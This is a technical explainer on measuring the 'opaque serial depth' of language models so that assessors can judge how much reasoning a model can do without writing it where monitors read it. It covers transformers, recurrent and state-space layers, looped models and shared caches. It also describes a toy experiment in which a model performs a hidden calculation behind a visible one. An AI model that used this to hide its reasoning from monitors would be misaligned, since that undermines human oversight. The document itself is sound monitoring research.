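*d* is the width, *S* is the sequence length and the brackets mean rounding up. The formula assumes that every layer attends to the whole context, that the feed-forward network is four times as wide as the vectors, and that each head has about 128 numbers. Gemma 3 1B meets none of these assumptions, yet the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, within about 1% of the detailed count. The errors partly cancel because the model's attention windows make it shallower than the formula assumes, while its larger heads and feed-forward networks make it deeper.

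As developers build larger models, they add width as well as layers, so depth grows slowly. Across open models, Redwood found that depth rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, the weights a model uses for any one token. A model with 16 times as many active parameters would be about twice as deep.

Redwood uses this to project future depth. Under a well-known rule for training models efficiently, data increases in proportion to active parameters, so parameters should grow with the square root of training compute, and depth with the eighth root. If compute for leading models keeps rising fivefold a year, depth would rise by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. This is an extrapolation from open models, and Redwood accepts that developers may find it worthwhile to add layers faster.

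By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed one exceeded twice that. Developers have mostly increased sequential computation by letting models write more. Chaining nine forward passes of Gemma 3 1B through hidden vectors would give even that small model a depth above 17,000.

### The automatic calculator

Counting depth by hand can take several hours for a new architecture. Brown-Cohen and colleagues released a calculator that does it in seconds for networks written in JAX, a library for numerical computing. JAX breaks a network into elementary operations, and the calculator adds up their depths along every path. Rules for about 75 operations were enough to handle Gemma 3. The calculator needs only the architecture, so a developer can run it before training the model.

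The calculator gives a depth of 5,728 for Gemma 3 1B, compared with 4,490 when calculated by hand. Its figures for the four Gemma 3 models are 27% to 29% too high because it follows the code as written and misses shortcuts. For example, when code multiplies six numbers by weights, adds the products and then adds a constant, the calculator counts five gates in a row. Treating the constant as a seventh term in the sum reduces this to four.

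The overestimate is consistent enough that it hardly affects comparisons. The calculator puts Gemma 3 27B at 2.6 times the depth of the 1B model, as do the hand counts. It also picks up details in the code that a person might overlook. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, drafted the hand counts, and people then checked them. If a network uses an operation that the calculator doesn't support, someone has to work out a formula and add it.

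Most assessors should therefore run the calculator first. A hand count is worth the effort when a model comes close to an agreed limit, or when the developer wants the tightest bound it can justify.

### Are mixture-of-experts models shallower?

A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative feed-forward networks in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. A dense model uses all its weights every time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their calculator on one mixture-of-experts design and concluded that such models are likely to have lower depth. The two models they compared differ in several other ways:

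| | Mixture-of-experts example | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 11 billion | 12 billion |
| Total parameters | 91 billion | 12 billion |
| Layers | 28 | 48 |
| Vector width | 2,048 | 3,840 |
| Context | 512 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| Calculated depth | 4,096 | 11,268 |

The large difference in context length explains little of the gap in depth, because depth depends on the logarithm of context length. Cutting Gemma 3 12B's context to 512 tokens would lower its hand-counted depth by only about 2%. The number of layers matters much more. Scaling Gemma's result down to 28 layers gives about 6,570, which closes roughly two thirds of the gap.

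The example is also shallower per layer, at about 146 gates against 235. Its narrower vectors explain a small part of the difference. Gemma's extra normalisation steps may explain more, since about 50 of the 179 gates in the hand count for a typical Gemma 3 12B layer come from steps that simpler transformers often omit. The published description of the mixture-of-experts model calls it "vanilla" and doesn't list its normalisation steps.

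The comparison does not show that the experts themselves reduce depth. In the general analysis of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an expert block is about as deep as an ordinary feed-forward network. Experts let a developer add parameters without adding layers. If depth scales with active parameters as in Redwood's trend, a model with 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active, would be about 1.7 times shallower than a dense model with 91 billion parameters. It might be no shallower than a dense model with 11 billion. An assessor should compute the depth of the proposed design rather than assume that it is shallower because it uses experts.

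### A loop that inflates the score

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with 61 layers, has a much higher depth than similar transformers because of a calculation that contributes almost nothing to its reasoning. It runs the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm twice in every layer, repeatedly rescaling a small table of numbers until its rows and columns have the right sums. Each round depends on the one before, so the rounds form a long chain of gates. Redwood counts 100 gates per run, or 100 × 2 × 61 = 12,200 for the whole model.

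Each run takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights. Training can't teach the loop to do anything except rescale the table, and Redwood regards the high score as a flaw in its own definition. (Kimi-K3, another open model with a high score, is a less clear case because its extra depth comes from learned recurrent layers.)

The loop explains only part of the score. When Redwood excludes it, the longest remaining path is just 25% shorter. If all 12,200 gates lie on the original longest path, the remaining path must have at least 9,150 gates, or 150 per layer, which is still about twice the figure for a layer of Gemma 3 1B. To correct a score like this, an assessor has to rerun the search without the loop rather than subtract the loop's gates, because another long path may take its place.

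Redwood considers changing the definition instead. With gates that read 256-bit values, a whole run of the loop would fit into a single gate. But larger gates could also contain small learned parts of a network, so the definition would have to treat the weights as inputs. A loop over a larger table would need even larger gates. Another option is to weight each path by the amount of computation along it, but nobody has worked out how.

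For now, exceptions seem reasonable if developers justify them. A developer could disclose how much computation the loop does and how many learned weights it uses, without revealing the rest of the architecture. Assessors should then publish the depth with and without the loop, so readers can see how much the exception matters.

### What theory says about a fixed depth

Theorists have proved some limits on what a transformer can do without writing. Their results sort problems by the circuits needed to solve them as the input gets longer. Two classes matter most:

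- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. Their gates may take any number of inputs, and some gates output the majority vote of their inputs.
- NC¹ contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Li, Liu and colleagues call the assumption that NC¹ also contains problems outside TC⁰ "unproven but widely believed".

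Li, Liu and colleagues show that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, even if the precision of its numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length. With fixed precision, it can solve only problems in a smaller class, whose circuits have no majority gates, so it can't tell whether a sufficiently long string contains an odd or even number of ones.

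Following a ball under five cups is among the hardest problems in NC¹. David Barrington proved in 1986 that simple fixed-depth circuits can convert any problem in NC¹ into a question about repeatedly rearranging five objects. So the limit on following five cups with a fixed number of layers depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different.

Another theorem shows that a transformer that writes *T* tokens can carry out any circuit with *T* gates. Each token records the output of one gate. To write the next token, the model looks up which gate comes next, uses attention to fetch that gate's two inputs from the text, and computes the result. The circuit can have any depth because the count of hidden steps restarts with each written token.

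Li, Liu and colleagues also explain why a very short chain of thought adds so little power. If the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, there are few enough possible texts for a fixed-depth circuit to try them all at once and keep the consistent one. With longer texts, the number of possibilities grows too fast for this shortcut.

They also trained small transformers on tasks other than the cup problem. A chain of thought greatly improved accuracy, especially in shallow models, on two tasks that theorists believe are inherently sequential: repeatedly squaring a number and evaluating a circuit gate by gate. On addition modulo 7, which is easy to split into independent parts, shallow models did well on moderately long inputs without a chain of thought, though it still helped on longer ones.

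These theorems support the argument for monitoring, but an assessor can't use them to determine what a particular model can do in one forward pass, because they concern inputs that grow without limit and real models have a fixed maximum context. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, a transformer with *d* layers can handle problems such as the five-cup game up to a length of 2^(*cd*), where *c* is a constant. If *c* were 1, a model with 26 layers could handle 67 million swaps, about 2,000 times the context of Gemma 3 1B. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) cites a proof that logarithmic depth is enough for any process with a fixed number of states.

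The theorems also apply only to transformers that must be right on every input, so a model that is right 95% of the time could stay within the limit. The positive results are similarly limited because Li, Liu and colleagues allow a different network for each input length and prove only that suitable weights exist, though training may never find them.

Problems that are harder to split into parts offer firmer support. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* lists several, including circuit evaluation and some systems of linear equations, that transformers can't solve for all input lengths even if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. This also depends on an unproved conjecture that some problems solvable in polynomial time have no fast parallel solution. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) describes another conjecture, which researchers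 use to argue that the number of parallel rounds needed to find which points in a network are connected grows with the logarithm of the network's size.

The protection that low depth gives therefore depends on what kind of problem a dangerous task resembles. If it resembles the cup game, one forward pass may be enough for a very long sequence. If it resembles circuit evaluation, or the kind of planning that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite, nobody knows how to compress the steps, and a model that needs many steps would have to write some of them down.

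## Check for state carried along the sequence: recurrent and state-space layers

All of these limits assume that only attention carries information from one token to the next. A recurrent layer also carries information forward, in a fixed-size block of numbers called its state. At every token, it computes a new state from the old state and the token's input. A hidden path can therefore reach a later token without moving up a layer.

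Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound the length of such a path. It can go up at most *L* times, once per layer, and right at most *T* times, once per token. Each move operates on vectors of width *D* and adds on the order of log *D* gates to the path, so the depth is O((*L* + *T*) log *D*). The two counts add rather than multiply because the path can never go back down. With 26 layers and 32,768 tokens, a path could make 32,794 moves instead of 26, and each additional token would allow one more.

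This formula fits layers with a nonlinear update. Recent language models mostly use layers with a linear update, for which the formula gives a value that is far too high.

### Eight tokens, one at a time and in parallel

The simplest linear update acts on a single number:

*h*ₜ = *a*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ

Here *a*ₜ sets how much of the old state to keep and *b*ₜ is what the new token adds. The layer computes both from the token's input and never from the old state. Suppose the state starts at 1 and eight tokens give these values:

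| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| *b* | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| State | 3 | 6 | 18 | 20 | 41 | 45 | 91 | 96 |

Filling in the bottom row from left to right takes eight updates in sequence, because each needs the result of the one before.

The other way is to merge the updates before applying them. Token 1 turns any state *h* into 2*h* + 1, and token 2 then adds 3, so the two together turn *h* into 2*h* + 4. Nobody needs to know *h* to work this out. In general, an update (*a*, *b*) followed by (*a*′, *b*′) merges into a single update with multiplier *a*′*a* and addition *a*′*b* + *b*′. Merging neighbours gives:

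| Stage | Merged updates |
|---|---|
| 1 | Tokens 1–2: 2*h* + 4; tokens 3–4: 3*h* + 2; tokens 5–6: 2*h* + 5; tokens 7–8: 2*h* + 6 |
| 2 | Tokens 1–4: 6*h* + 14; tokens 5–8: 4*h* + 16 |
| 3 | Tokens 1–8: 24*h* + 72 |

With a starting state of 1, the last line gives 96, as before. All merges within a stage happen at the same time, so eight tokens take three stages. The software computes the states in between from the same pieces. For token 7, it merges the pieces for tokens 1–4, tokens 5–6 and token 7. Programmers call this method a parallel scan, and it follows the same doubling pattern as the cup game.

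For 32,768 tokens, the scan takes 15 stages. Each stage multiplies and then adds, so the total is 30 gates by DeepMind's counting rules, compared with 65,536 if the updates run one after another. Doubling the text adds two gates to the scan.

The method works because two linear updates merge into one that is no more complicated than either. Classical recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function in each update, such as one that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Combining two such updates nests one nonlinear function inside another, and in general no single update of the same form gives the same result.

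One fallback would be a table that lists the next state for every possible state. Tables merge as easily as linear updates do, and for five cups they are tiny. But a table for a state of *B* bits needs 2^*B* entries, so beyond about 86 bits a single table would exceed Redwood's cap of 10²⁶ gates. A state of 1,000 numbers at 16 bits each has 16,000 bits.

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that nonlinear recurrent networks fit into circuits whose depth grows only with the square of log *T*, provided the precision of their numbers grows no faster than log *T*. Those circuits are polynomial in size, but the exponent rises with the width of the state, so nobody could build one for a realistic layer. Redwood's fixed cap rules these circuits out, though a polynomial limit might not. In practice, a nonlinear layer's depth grows with every token.

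### Four designs

The LSTM, from 1997, is the best-known nonlinear recurrent network, and the sLSTM is a modern nonlinear descendant. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) reports that both can track the state of any system with finitely many states but are hard to parallelise across a sequence. The sLSTM is one of two layer types in the xLSTM architecture. The other, the mLSTM, is linear, so an assessor needs to know which layers a particular xLSTM model contains.

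Mamba is a state-space model. Each number in its state has its own multiplier, between 0 and 1, which depends on the current token. The layer therefore runs many copies of the eight-token example side by side, and the copies don't interact until the layer reads out its result. Its scan over 32,768 tokens takes about 30 gates, which is about the same as attention takes for scoring, weighting and summing in a windowed layer of Gemma 3 1B.

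A DeltaNet layer stores a matrix that works like a small lookup table from keys to values. At each token it partly erases whatever the table holds under the token's key *k* and writes a new value *v* there. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives the update for the gated version:

**S**ₜ = *α*ₜ(**I** − *β*ₜ**k**ₜ**k**ₜᵀ)**S**ₜ₋₁ + *β*ₜ**k**ₜ**v**ₜᵀ

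**I** is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged, *α* fades the whole table, and *β* sets how strongly to erase and write. The update is still linear in **S**, so a scan works, but merging two updates now requires multiplying two matrices. If keys have 128 numbers, this takes about 9 gates per stage, or 135 for 15 stages. As a rough estimate, replacing attention with such a scan would increase a windowed layer of Gemma 3 1B from 169 gates to about 270.

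Hybrids combine attention layers with recurrent ones. A hidden path can run through every layer, so the layers' depths add up. One nonlinear recurrent layer is enough to make the whole model's depth grow with every token.

| Design | Update at each token | Growth of hidden path with text length *T* | Can a fixed number of layers follow five cups at any length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, sLSTM | Nonlinear, mixes the numbers in the state | In proportion to *T* | Yes |
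| Mamba | Linear, scales each number separately | With log *T* | No, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ |
| DeltaNet | Linear, mixes the numbers in the state | With a power of log *T* | Yes, if *β* can reach 2 |
| Hybrid with attention | Depends on the layer | As fast as in its deepest type of layer | Yes, if one of its layer types can |

### Running a model recurrently doesn't make it deep

When a Mamba or DeltaNet model generates text, the software normally keeps the state and updates it once per token. An assessor who counts these hidden updates could greatly overestimate the model's depth, because depth depends on the function being computed, not on how the code computes it. The scan computes the same function in far fewer sequential steps, so a shallow parallel computation could rebuild the state from the text, as with the KV cache.

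*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* accordingly scores these models by their parallel form even when they run recurrently. Compared with a transformer, it gives Mamba a logarithmic overhead and DeltaNet a somewhat larger one, a power of the logarithm. It rates both "moderate" relative to designs that remove the token bottleneck altogether. A nonlinear recurrent layer that read a million tokens would have a path of at least a million gates, while no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 by Redwood's count.

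Kimi-K3, an open model, is the main current example. It uses a variant of gated DeltaNet called Kimi Delta Attention, which makes it much deeper per layer than an ordinary transformer. Redwood says open models had hardly gotten deeper for years and describes Kimi-K3 as a very recent exception. Redwood finds the change somewhat concerning for monitoring, but probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers. A plausible reason is that the extra gates all merge linear updates, whereas each stacked layer can apply a new nonlinear step.

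Some other designs have also reached a large scale. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues name RWKV-7, whose update resembles DeltaNet's, alongside the Kimi team's work.

A product name doesn't settle which case applies. Grazzi and colleagues mention variants of DeltaNet whose recurrence is nonlinear, and these lose the scan. An assessor should look at the update itself:

- Do the multipliers or additions depend on the previous state? In an LSTM they do. In Mamba and DeltaNet they depend only on the current input to the layer.
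- Does a nonlinear function act on the state between one token and the next? Mamba applies one to the layer's output, which doesn't prevent a scan.
- Does the layer's input at one token include anything that a higher layer computed at an earlier token? If it does, the inputs aren't all available in advance, and a scan within the layer no longer shortens the path.

If all three answers are no, the assessor can compute depth from the scan. DeepMind's automatic calculator follows the code as written, so it will probably report a much higher figure unless the assessor runs it on the parallel version.

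### The illusion of state

A longer hidden path helps a model only if it can perform the right kind of computation, and Mamba's mostly can't. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that Mamba and an earlier state-space model, S4, can solve only problems in TC⁰, the same class that limits transformers with a fixed number of layers. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, neither model can track a ball under one of five cups through arbitrarily many swaps. The proof assumes that numerical precision grows logarithmically with input length.

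When the recurrence is unrolled, the state after any token is a sum of the earlier tokens' contributions, each multiplied by every multiplier that came later. In Mamba, those multipliers are separate numbers for each entry of the state. In S4, the same fixed matrix applies at every token, so the product is a power of that matrix. The circuits that define TC⁰ can compute both long products of numbers and powers of a fixed matrix at a fixed depth, because their gates take any number of inputs. The long chain of updates therefore adds no sequential power beyond what a transformer has. Products of many different matrices are harder to compute, so DeltaNet, whose matrix changes from token to token, may have more sequential power.

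Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal also trained models on three tasks with 60 elements each, so differences between the tasks come from structure rather than size. In the hardest, each token stood for one of the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, and after every token the model had to name the combined rearrangement so far. Order also mattered in the second task, but theory places it within TC⁰. The third was addition modulo 60, in which order doesn't matter. For each sequence length, the researchers looked for the smallest number of layers that reached 90% accuracy.

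A classical recurrent network needed only one layer on all three tasks, however long the sequence. On both tasks where order mattered, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences got longer. The state-space models had a small practical advantage, since the transformer needed at least as many layers and often more. The result on the second task shows either that training can fall short of the theoretical limit or that the true limit for these architectures is lower than TC⁰.

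### A hidden task behind a visible one

A toy experiment tested whether a model can do one calculation silently while it writes out another, which is closer to the worry about monitoring. The model read words such as "two", "double" and "one". Its visible task was to keep a running total of the letters in them, modulo 5, writing down each intermediate total. Its hidden task was to apply the operations that the words name, also modulo 5, so that "two" adds 2 and "double" multiplies by 2. It could write nothing about this hidden calculation until the end. Training began with one-word sequences and added a word each time the model mastered the current length.

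A four-layer transformer did better than a four-layer Mamba, although the experimenter had expected Mamba to win because it has a recurrent state. Mamba did worse because the numbers in its state can't influence one another. Suppose one entry stands for "the value is 2" and another for "the value is 4". When "double" arrives, the layer should switch off the first and switch on the second, but the update to the second entry doesn't depend on the first. A modified Mamba whose entries could interact between tokens solved the hidden task. Removing the nonlinear function from that modified step slightly improved the results, so a linear recurrence can carry hidden serial work if it mixes the numbers in its state.

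The experimenter also trained transformers with one to five layers. Each extra step of hidden calculation took about three extra layers, though in theory one should be enough. These were tiny models trained on about a million examples of one artificial task, and longer training would probably have narrowed the gap. The modified Mamba ran very inefficiently on current chips, but other researchers have since found ways to mix the state efficiently.

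### Getting state tracking back

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal tried two changes to state-space models. The first puts a nonlinear function inside each update. This gives the model the power of a classical recurrent network, but the model can no longer use the scan that makes training fast. The second uses a full transition matrix that depends on the current token. One such layer can recognise any pattern that a finite-state machine can, and it can still use a scan. In their experiments it matched the classical network, but they were less sure that it would work at scale, because long products of matrices can make training signals vanish or explode.

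Grazzi and colleagues found a change that takes less compute. In the standard versions of Mamba and DeltaNet, an update can shrink or preserve parts of the state but can't reverse their sign, because its multipliers (or eigenvalues, if the update is a matrix) range from 0 to 1. Grazzi and colleagues extended that range to −1 to 1.

The effect is easiest to see in parity, the task of determining whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. If the state *h* starts at 0 and each 1 in the input changes it to −*h* + 1, the state alternates between 0 for even and 1 for odd. With multipliers that can't go below 0, a long run of ones makes the state converge or grow without limit, so the model eventually can't tell odd from even. In experiments that trained on sequences of up to 40 bits and tested on sequences of 40 to 256, allowing negative multipliers raised the accuracy of models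 with separate multipliers from chance to perfect.

In DeltaNet, the change is to let *β* go up to 2. One update can then swap two cups in the cup game. The ball's position can be represented as five numbers, with a 1 for the cup that hides it and 0 for the others. If the key is the direction from cup 1 to cup 2 and there is nothing new to write, an update with *β* = 2 turns (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). With *β* = 1 it produces (½, ½, 0, 0, 0), which no longer shows which of the two cups hides the ball. A single layer with the wider range can therefore track one swap per token, however long the text is.

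This adds almost no overhead to parallel training, because the scan works the same way. Grazzi and colleagues trained modified versions of both architectures with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Training remained stable, the models performed about as well as the originals on general text, and the modified DeltaNet predicted code and mathematics better than the original.

Computed depth does not capture this difference. A DeltaNet with *β* capped at 1 and one with *β* up to 2 have the same circuit and therefore the same computed depth, but only the second has a simple one-layer method for following the cups. A report on a DeltaNet model should therefore give the range of *β* beside the depth. However, capping *β* at 1 is not a reliable safeguard. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* points out that the proof that a capped layer cannot compute parity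 assumes unrounded multiplication, and it constructs a layer with *β* no higher than 1 that uses rounding to tell odd from even.

Linear recurrence still has limits. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues place DeltaNet and RWKV-7 in a complexity class just above NC¹. They estimate that, for texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, the hardest problems in this class take about three times as many sequential steps as those in NC¹. Even at low precision, nonlinear networks can express problems that probably need far deeper circuits, with depth growing as the square of the logarithm of the text's length. At those lengths the logarithm is 16 to 20, so these problems would take 256 to 400 steps. In their experiments, which agreed with the theory, only nonlinear networks did well at deciding whether points in a graph are connected. Both nonlinear networks and DeltaNet-type layers learned to multiply long sequences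 of matrices, which transformers and Mamba failed to learn.

### What trained models do with the extra room

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* also introduces StateBench, a test with sequences of up to 64,000 state changes. Its four levels correspond to operations in a computer program: setting a variable once, overwriting it with a new value, updating it from its own value (*x* = *x* + 5), and swapping two variables. The cup game belongs to the last level.

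Small models trained directly on these tasks mostly behaved as theory predicts. At the first three levels, models with recurrent layers handled sequences much longer than those they had trained on, but at the fourth they did so only to a limited extent. Transformers failed on longer sequences even at the first level, and they couldn't learn the fourth level at its training length.

Pretrained language models showed much less benefit from recurrence. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tested open models of several architectures, including hybrids and two variants of Olmo 3 7B. All did well at setting variables once, did clearly worse at overwriting them, and failed completely at swapping them. Closed models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did well at the first two levels of the benchmark, but their accuracy on the other levels fell as sequences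 got longer, reaching almost zero on the hardest problems.

So current hybrids don't seem to use their state for the hardest kind of tracking, even where the architecture would permit it. This is some reassurance about today's models, but little about a future model trained specifically for state tracking, since the small models learned much of it when their training data required it.

### The case for more recurrence

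Some researchers want language models to do more of this work without writing it out. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) of Google DeepMind argue that a transformer pushes its representation of the situation one layer deeper with each update, until it runs out of layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, warn that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures to keep reasoning readable.

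In one example from Mozer and colleagues, a man called Fred takes the day off, picks up his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended footwear for a river bank, then answered that Fred would very likely find a cash machine there. An earlier study of Gemma 2 9B, which they cite, suggests how this can happen. The model's early layers did not resolve the meaning of "bank", but its later layers resolved it as a river bank. When the model processed the next words, its early layers had no access to that result and could default to the more common meaning.

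Written reasoning can feed a conclusion back into the bottom layer of the stack, but Mozer and colleagues call this a "cop out" for inferences that people make automatically. People reading a novel, for example, don't have to keep reminding themselves how two characters are related. Writing these inferences down also uses computation and context.

Their examples support the diagnosis better than the remedy. They concede that newer models make the "bank" mistake much less often, and they don't test a recurrent model on it. In another example, Gemini 3 Thinking chose 42 in a number-guessing game, wrote it in its reasoning, and then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. The number was in the text, where the first layer could read it, so a lack of recurrence doesn't explain the error.

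The main obstacle to their proposal is inefficient training. Mozer and colleagues hold that a model can track arbitrary state indefinitely only if training also processes the sequence step by step, which wastes hardware built for parallel work. They suggest two ways to reduce this inefficiency. A model could update its recurrent state once per sentence instead of once per token, though the hidden path would still grow with the text, but more slowly. Or developers could pre-train an ordinary transformer in parallel and add recurrence in a later stage. A review of the pre-training architecture would miss that recurrence, so an assessor needs to check the layers again after the last stage of training and in the deployed version.

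## Check for repeated layers and what they write to the cache

A looped transformer also lengthens the hidden path, by running the same layers several times before it emits a token. Each extra loop adds a fixed amount of depth, which an assessor can count. The assessor also needs to check the cache, because some memory-saving methods let a token's first loop read what earlier tokens computed in their later loops. The hidden path then grows with every token, even if each token gets only a few loops.

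### Huginn

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn, an open looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. They thought reducing compute-intensive internal reasoning to a single word at every step was wasteful, and they hoped hidden reasoning would capture things that are hard to put into words, such as spatial thinking.

Huginn has eight layers. Two opening layers turn the text into vectors, then a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two closing layers produce the prediction. Each run of the block takes in the previous run's result and the opening layers' output, so the original input stays available. The first run uses random numbers in place of a previous result. If the block runs *k* times, each token passes through 2 + 4*k* + 2 layers, or 132 for 32 runs.

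The operator chooses the number of loops at run time. Huginn works with different loop counts because training used randomly chosen counts, averaging about 32 and occasionally much higher. The software can also stop early, once another loop hardly changes the prediction. In a test of this rule, questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than questions about high-school mathematics.

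Other looped models repeat their layers fewer times. The table uses figures from *LoopKV* (2026) and *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026). For NVIDIA's Dory-4B, the table counts only layers with attention.

| Model | Layers that run once | Layers that repeat | Usual loops | Layers each token passes through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 4 | 4 | 32 | 132 |
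| Ouro-1.4B | 0 | 24 | 4 | 96 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0 | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Dory-4B | 16 | 20 | 4 | 96 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 0 | 22 | 2 | 44 |

### Sixty layers run twice

Suppose one model has 120 separate layers and another runs 60 layers twice. In the standard looped design, each loop stores its own keys and values, so the second loop at a new token reads only what the second loop stored at earlier tokens. Both models then run 120 layer steps per token, and the output of a later step can reach an earlier step only through the sampled token.

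Their computed depths are also about the same. With vectors of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens, the approximate formula in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* gives 86 gates per layer, or 10,320 for either model. Running the 60 layers once would give 5,160. So *k* loops multiply the depth by at most about *k*, and by less when some layers don't repeat. For example, Huginn is 16.5 times as deep with 32 loops as with one.

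By the same formula, Huginn's depth is about 10,700 with 32 loops and 21,000 with 64. The second figure is higher than Redwood found for any open model that reasons in text, although Huginn has only eight layers of weights. Geiping and colleagues ran it with 64 loops, so an assessor who used the training average of 32 would have missed half the depth.

### Why developers share the cache

When each layer keeps a separate cache for every loop, cache memory grows in proportion to the number of loops, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026). Ouro-1.4B, with four loops, stores 768 KiB per token. A context of 32,768 tokens would therefore take 24 GiB, compared with 6 GiB if all four loops shared one cache.

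In *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (2026), sharing the cache across eight loops cut cache memory by a factor of 5.2. Sharing it between layers as well raised the total reduction to a factor of 36.8, and the system produced 3.1 to 16.5 times as much output in the same time. Because the savings are this large, an assessor should expect developers of looped models to share caches.

Developers can also save memory by looping a hybrid in which DeltaNet layers replace most of the attention layers. The remaining attention layers still need one cache per loop. An assessor should multiply the depth of the DeltaNet scan by the number of loops, because the scan runs again in each loop.

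### How a shared cache lets late results back in

Geiping and colleagues tried a simple form of cache sharing on Huginn. They gave each token a fixed number of cache slots, which the loops reuse in turn. With 16 slots, the 17th loop overwrites what the first loop stored.

A smaller case shows what this does to the hidden path. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token and has five slots:

1. At the first token, loops 1 to 5 fill slots 1 to 5. Loop 6 then overwrites slot 1, loop 7 overwrites slot 2, and so on until loop 10 overwrites slot 5.
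2. At the second token, loop 1 looks in slot 1 for the first token's keys and values. It finds the entry from loop 6, which already has five complete loops of work behind it.
3. The second token runs five more loops on top of that. Its own loop 6 then writes an entry with ten loops behind it to slot 1.
4. The third token's first loop reads that entry and continues from there.

The table counts the complete loops along this path.

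| Token | Loops behind the entry that its first loop reads | Loops behind the entry that it leaves in slot 1 | Loops behind its prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 4,995 | 5,000 | 5,005 |

Each token adds five loops to the hidden path, so after 1,000 tokens the path is about 5,000 loops long, but counting the loops for a single token would still give ten. The model must keep emitting tokens to get more loops, but the path doesn't pass through those tokens, so they could all be full stops.

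In a model with Huginn's layers, ten loops come to about 3,600 gates, and a path of 5,005 loops comes to about 1.6 million. This is an upper bound, but no known shortcut reduces it much, because each loop applies several nonlinear layers that a scan can't merge. Cache sharing has in effect turned the model into a nonlinear recurrent network.

For *k* loops and *c* slots, the gain per token is *c* × ⌊(*k* − 1)/*c*⌋ loops, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 32 loops, the gain is 16 loops per token for 16 slots and 28 for four slots, so the layout that saves more memory also lengthens the path more.

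The path grows this way only when the model processes tokens one at a time, as it does when writing. If the software processes a prompt in parallel, every token is in its first loop at the same time, and slot 1 still holds first-loop entries. The model can therefore compute different results for the same text depending on whether it read or wrote it. After the model writes a text, one parallel pass over it would not rebuild the cache exactly, though it would for an ordinary transformer.

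### Which cache layouts are safe

Sharing cache entries between loops lengthens the path only if an early loop can read an entry that a later loop wrote. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) describes several layouts that differ in whether it can. The table applies these and two others to a model that runs up to ten loops and writes 1,000 tokens.

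| Cache layout | What the next token's first loop reads | Longest hidden path |
|---|---|---|
| One slot for each loop | Loop 1 | 10 loops |
| One slot for each loop, with a token's last entry copied into any slots it skipped | Loop 1 | 10 loops |
| One slot, written only in the first loop | Loop 1 | 10 loops |
| Five slots, reused in turn | Loop 6 | 5,005 loops |
| One slot, overwritten in every loop | Loop 10 | 9,001 loops |

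The copied entries matter for models that can stop early. If a token stops after six loops, it leaves no entries for later tokens to read at loops 7 to 10. Copying the loop-6 entry into those slots is harmless, because only later loops read it. Geiping and colleagues describe reading "the last, deepest available KV states" of each earlier token. If the software reads the deepest entry only to fill gaps, the limit of ten loops holds. If every loop reads it, the path grows as it does with a single overwritten slot. The assessor has to check the code to see which rule applies.

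With the third layout, a developer can save memory without letting earlier loops read later loops' results. *LSTM-Style Looped Transformers with Shared KV Caches* (2026) mentions an existing model, a variant of Mixture-of-Recursions, that reuses the first loop's keys and values. The loss in quality may be small. *LoopFold* (2026) tested a related policy on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which kept the first entries computed at each loop depth and reused them later. This cut storage from seven caches to five and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.62 to 7.68. Overwriting the latest 64 positions with newer results brought perplexity back to 7.63. That improvement gives developers a reason to choose the overwriting version, and an assessor would then have to trace which loops read the newer entries.

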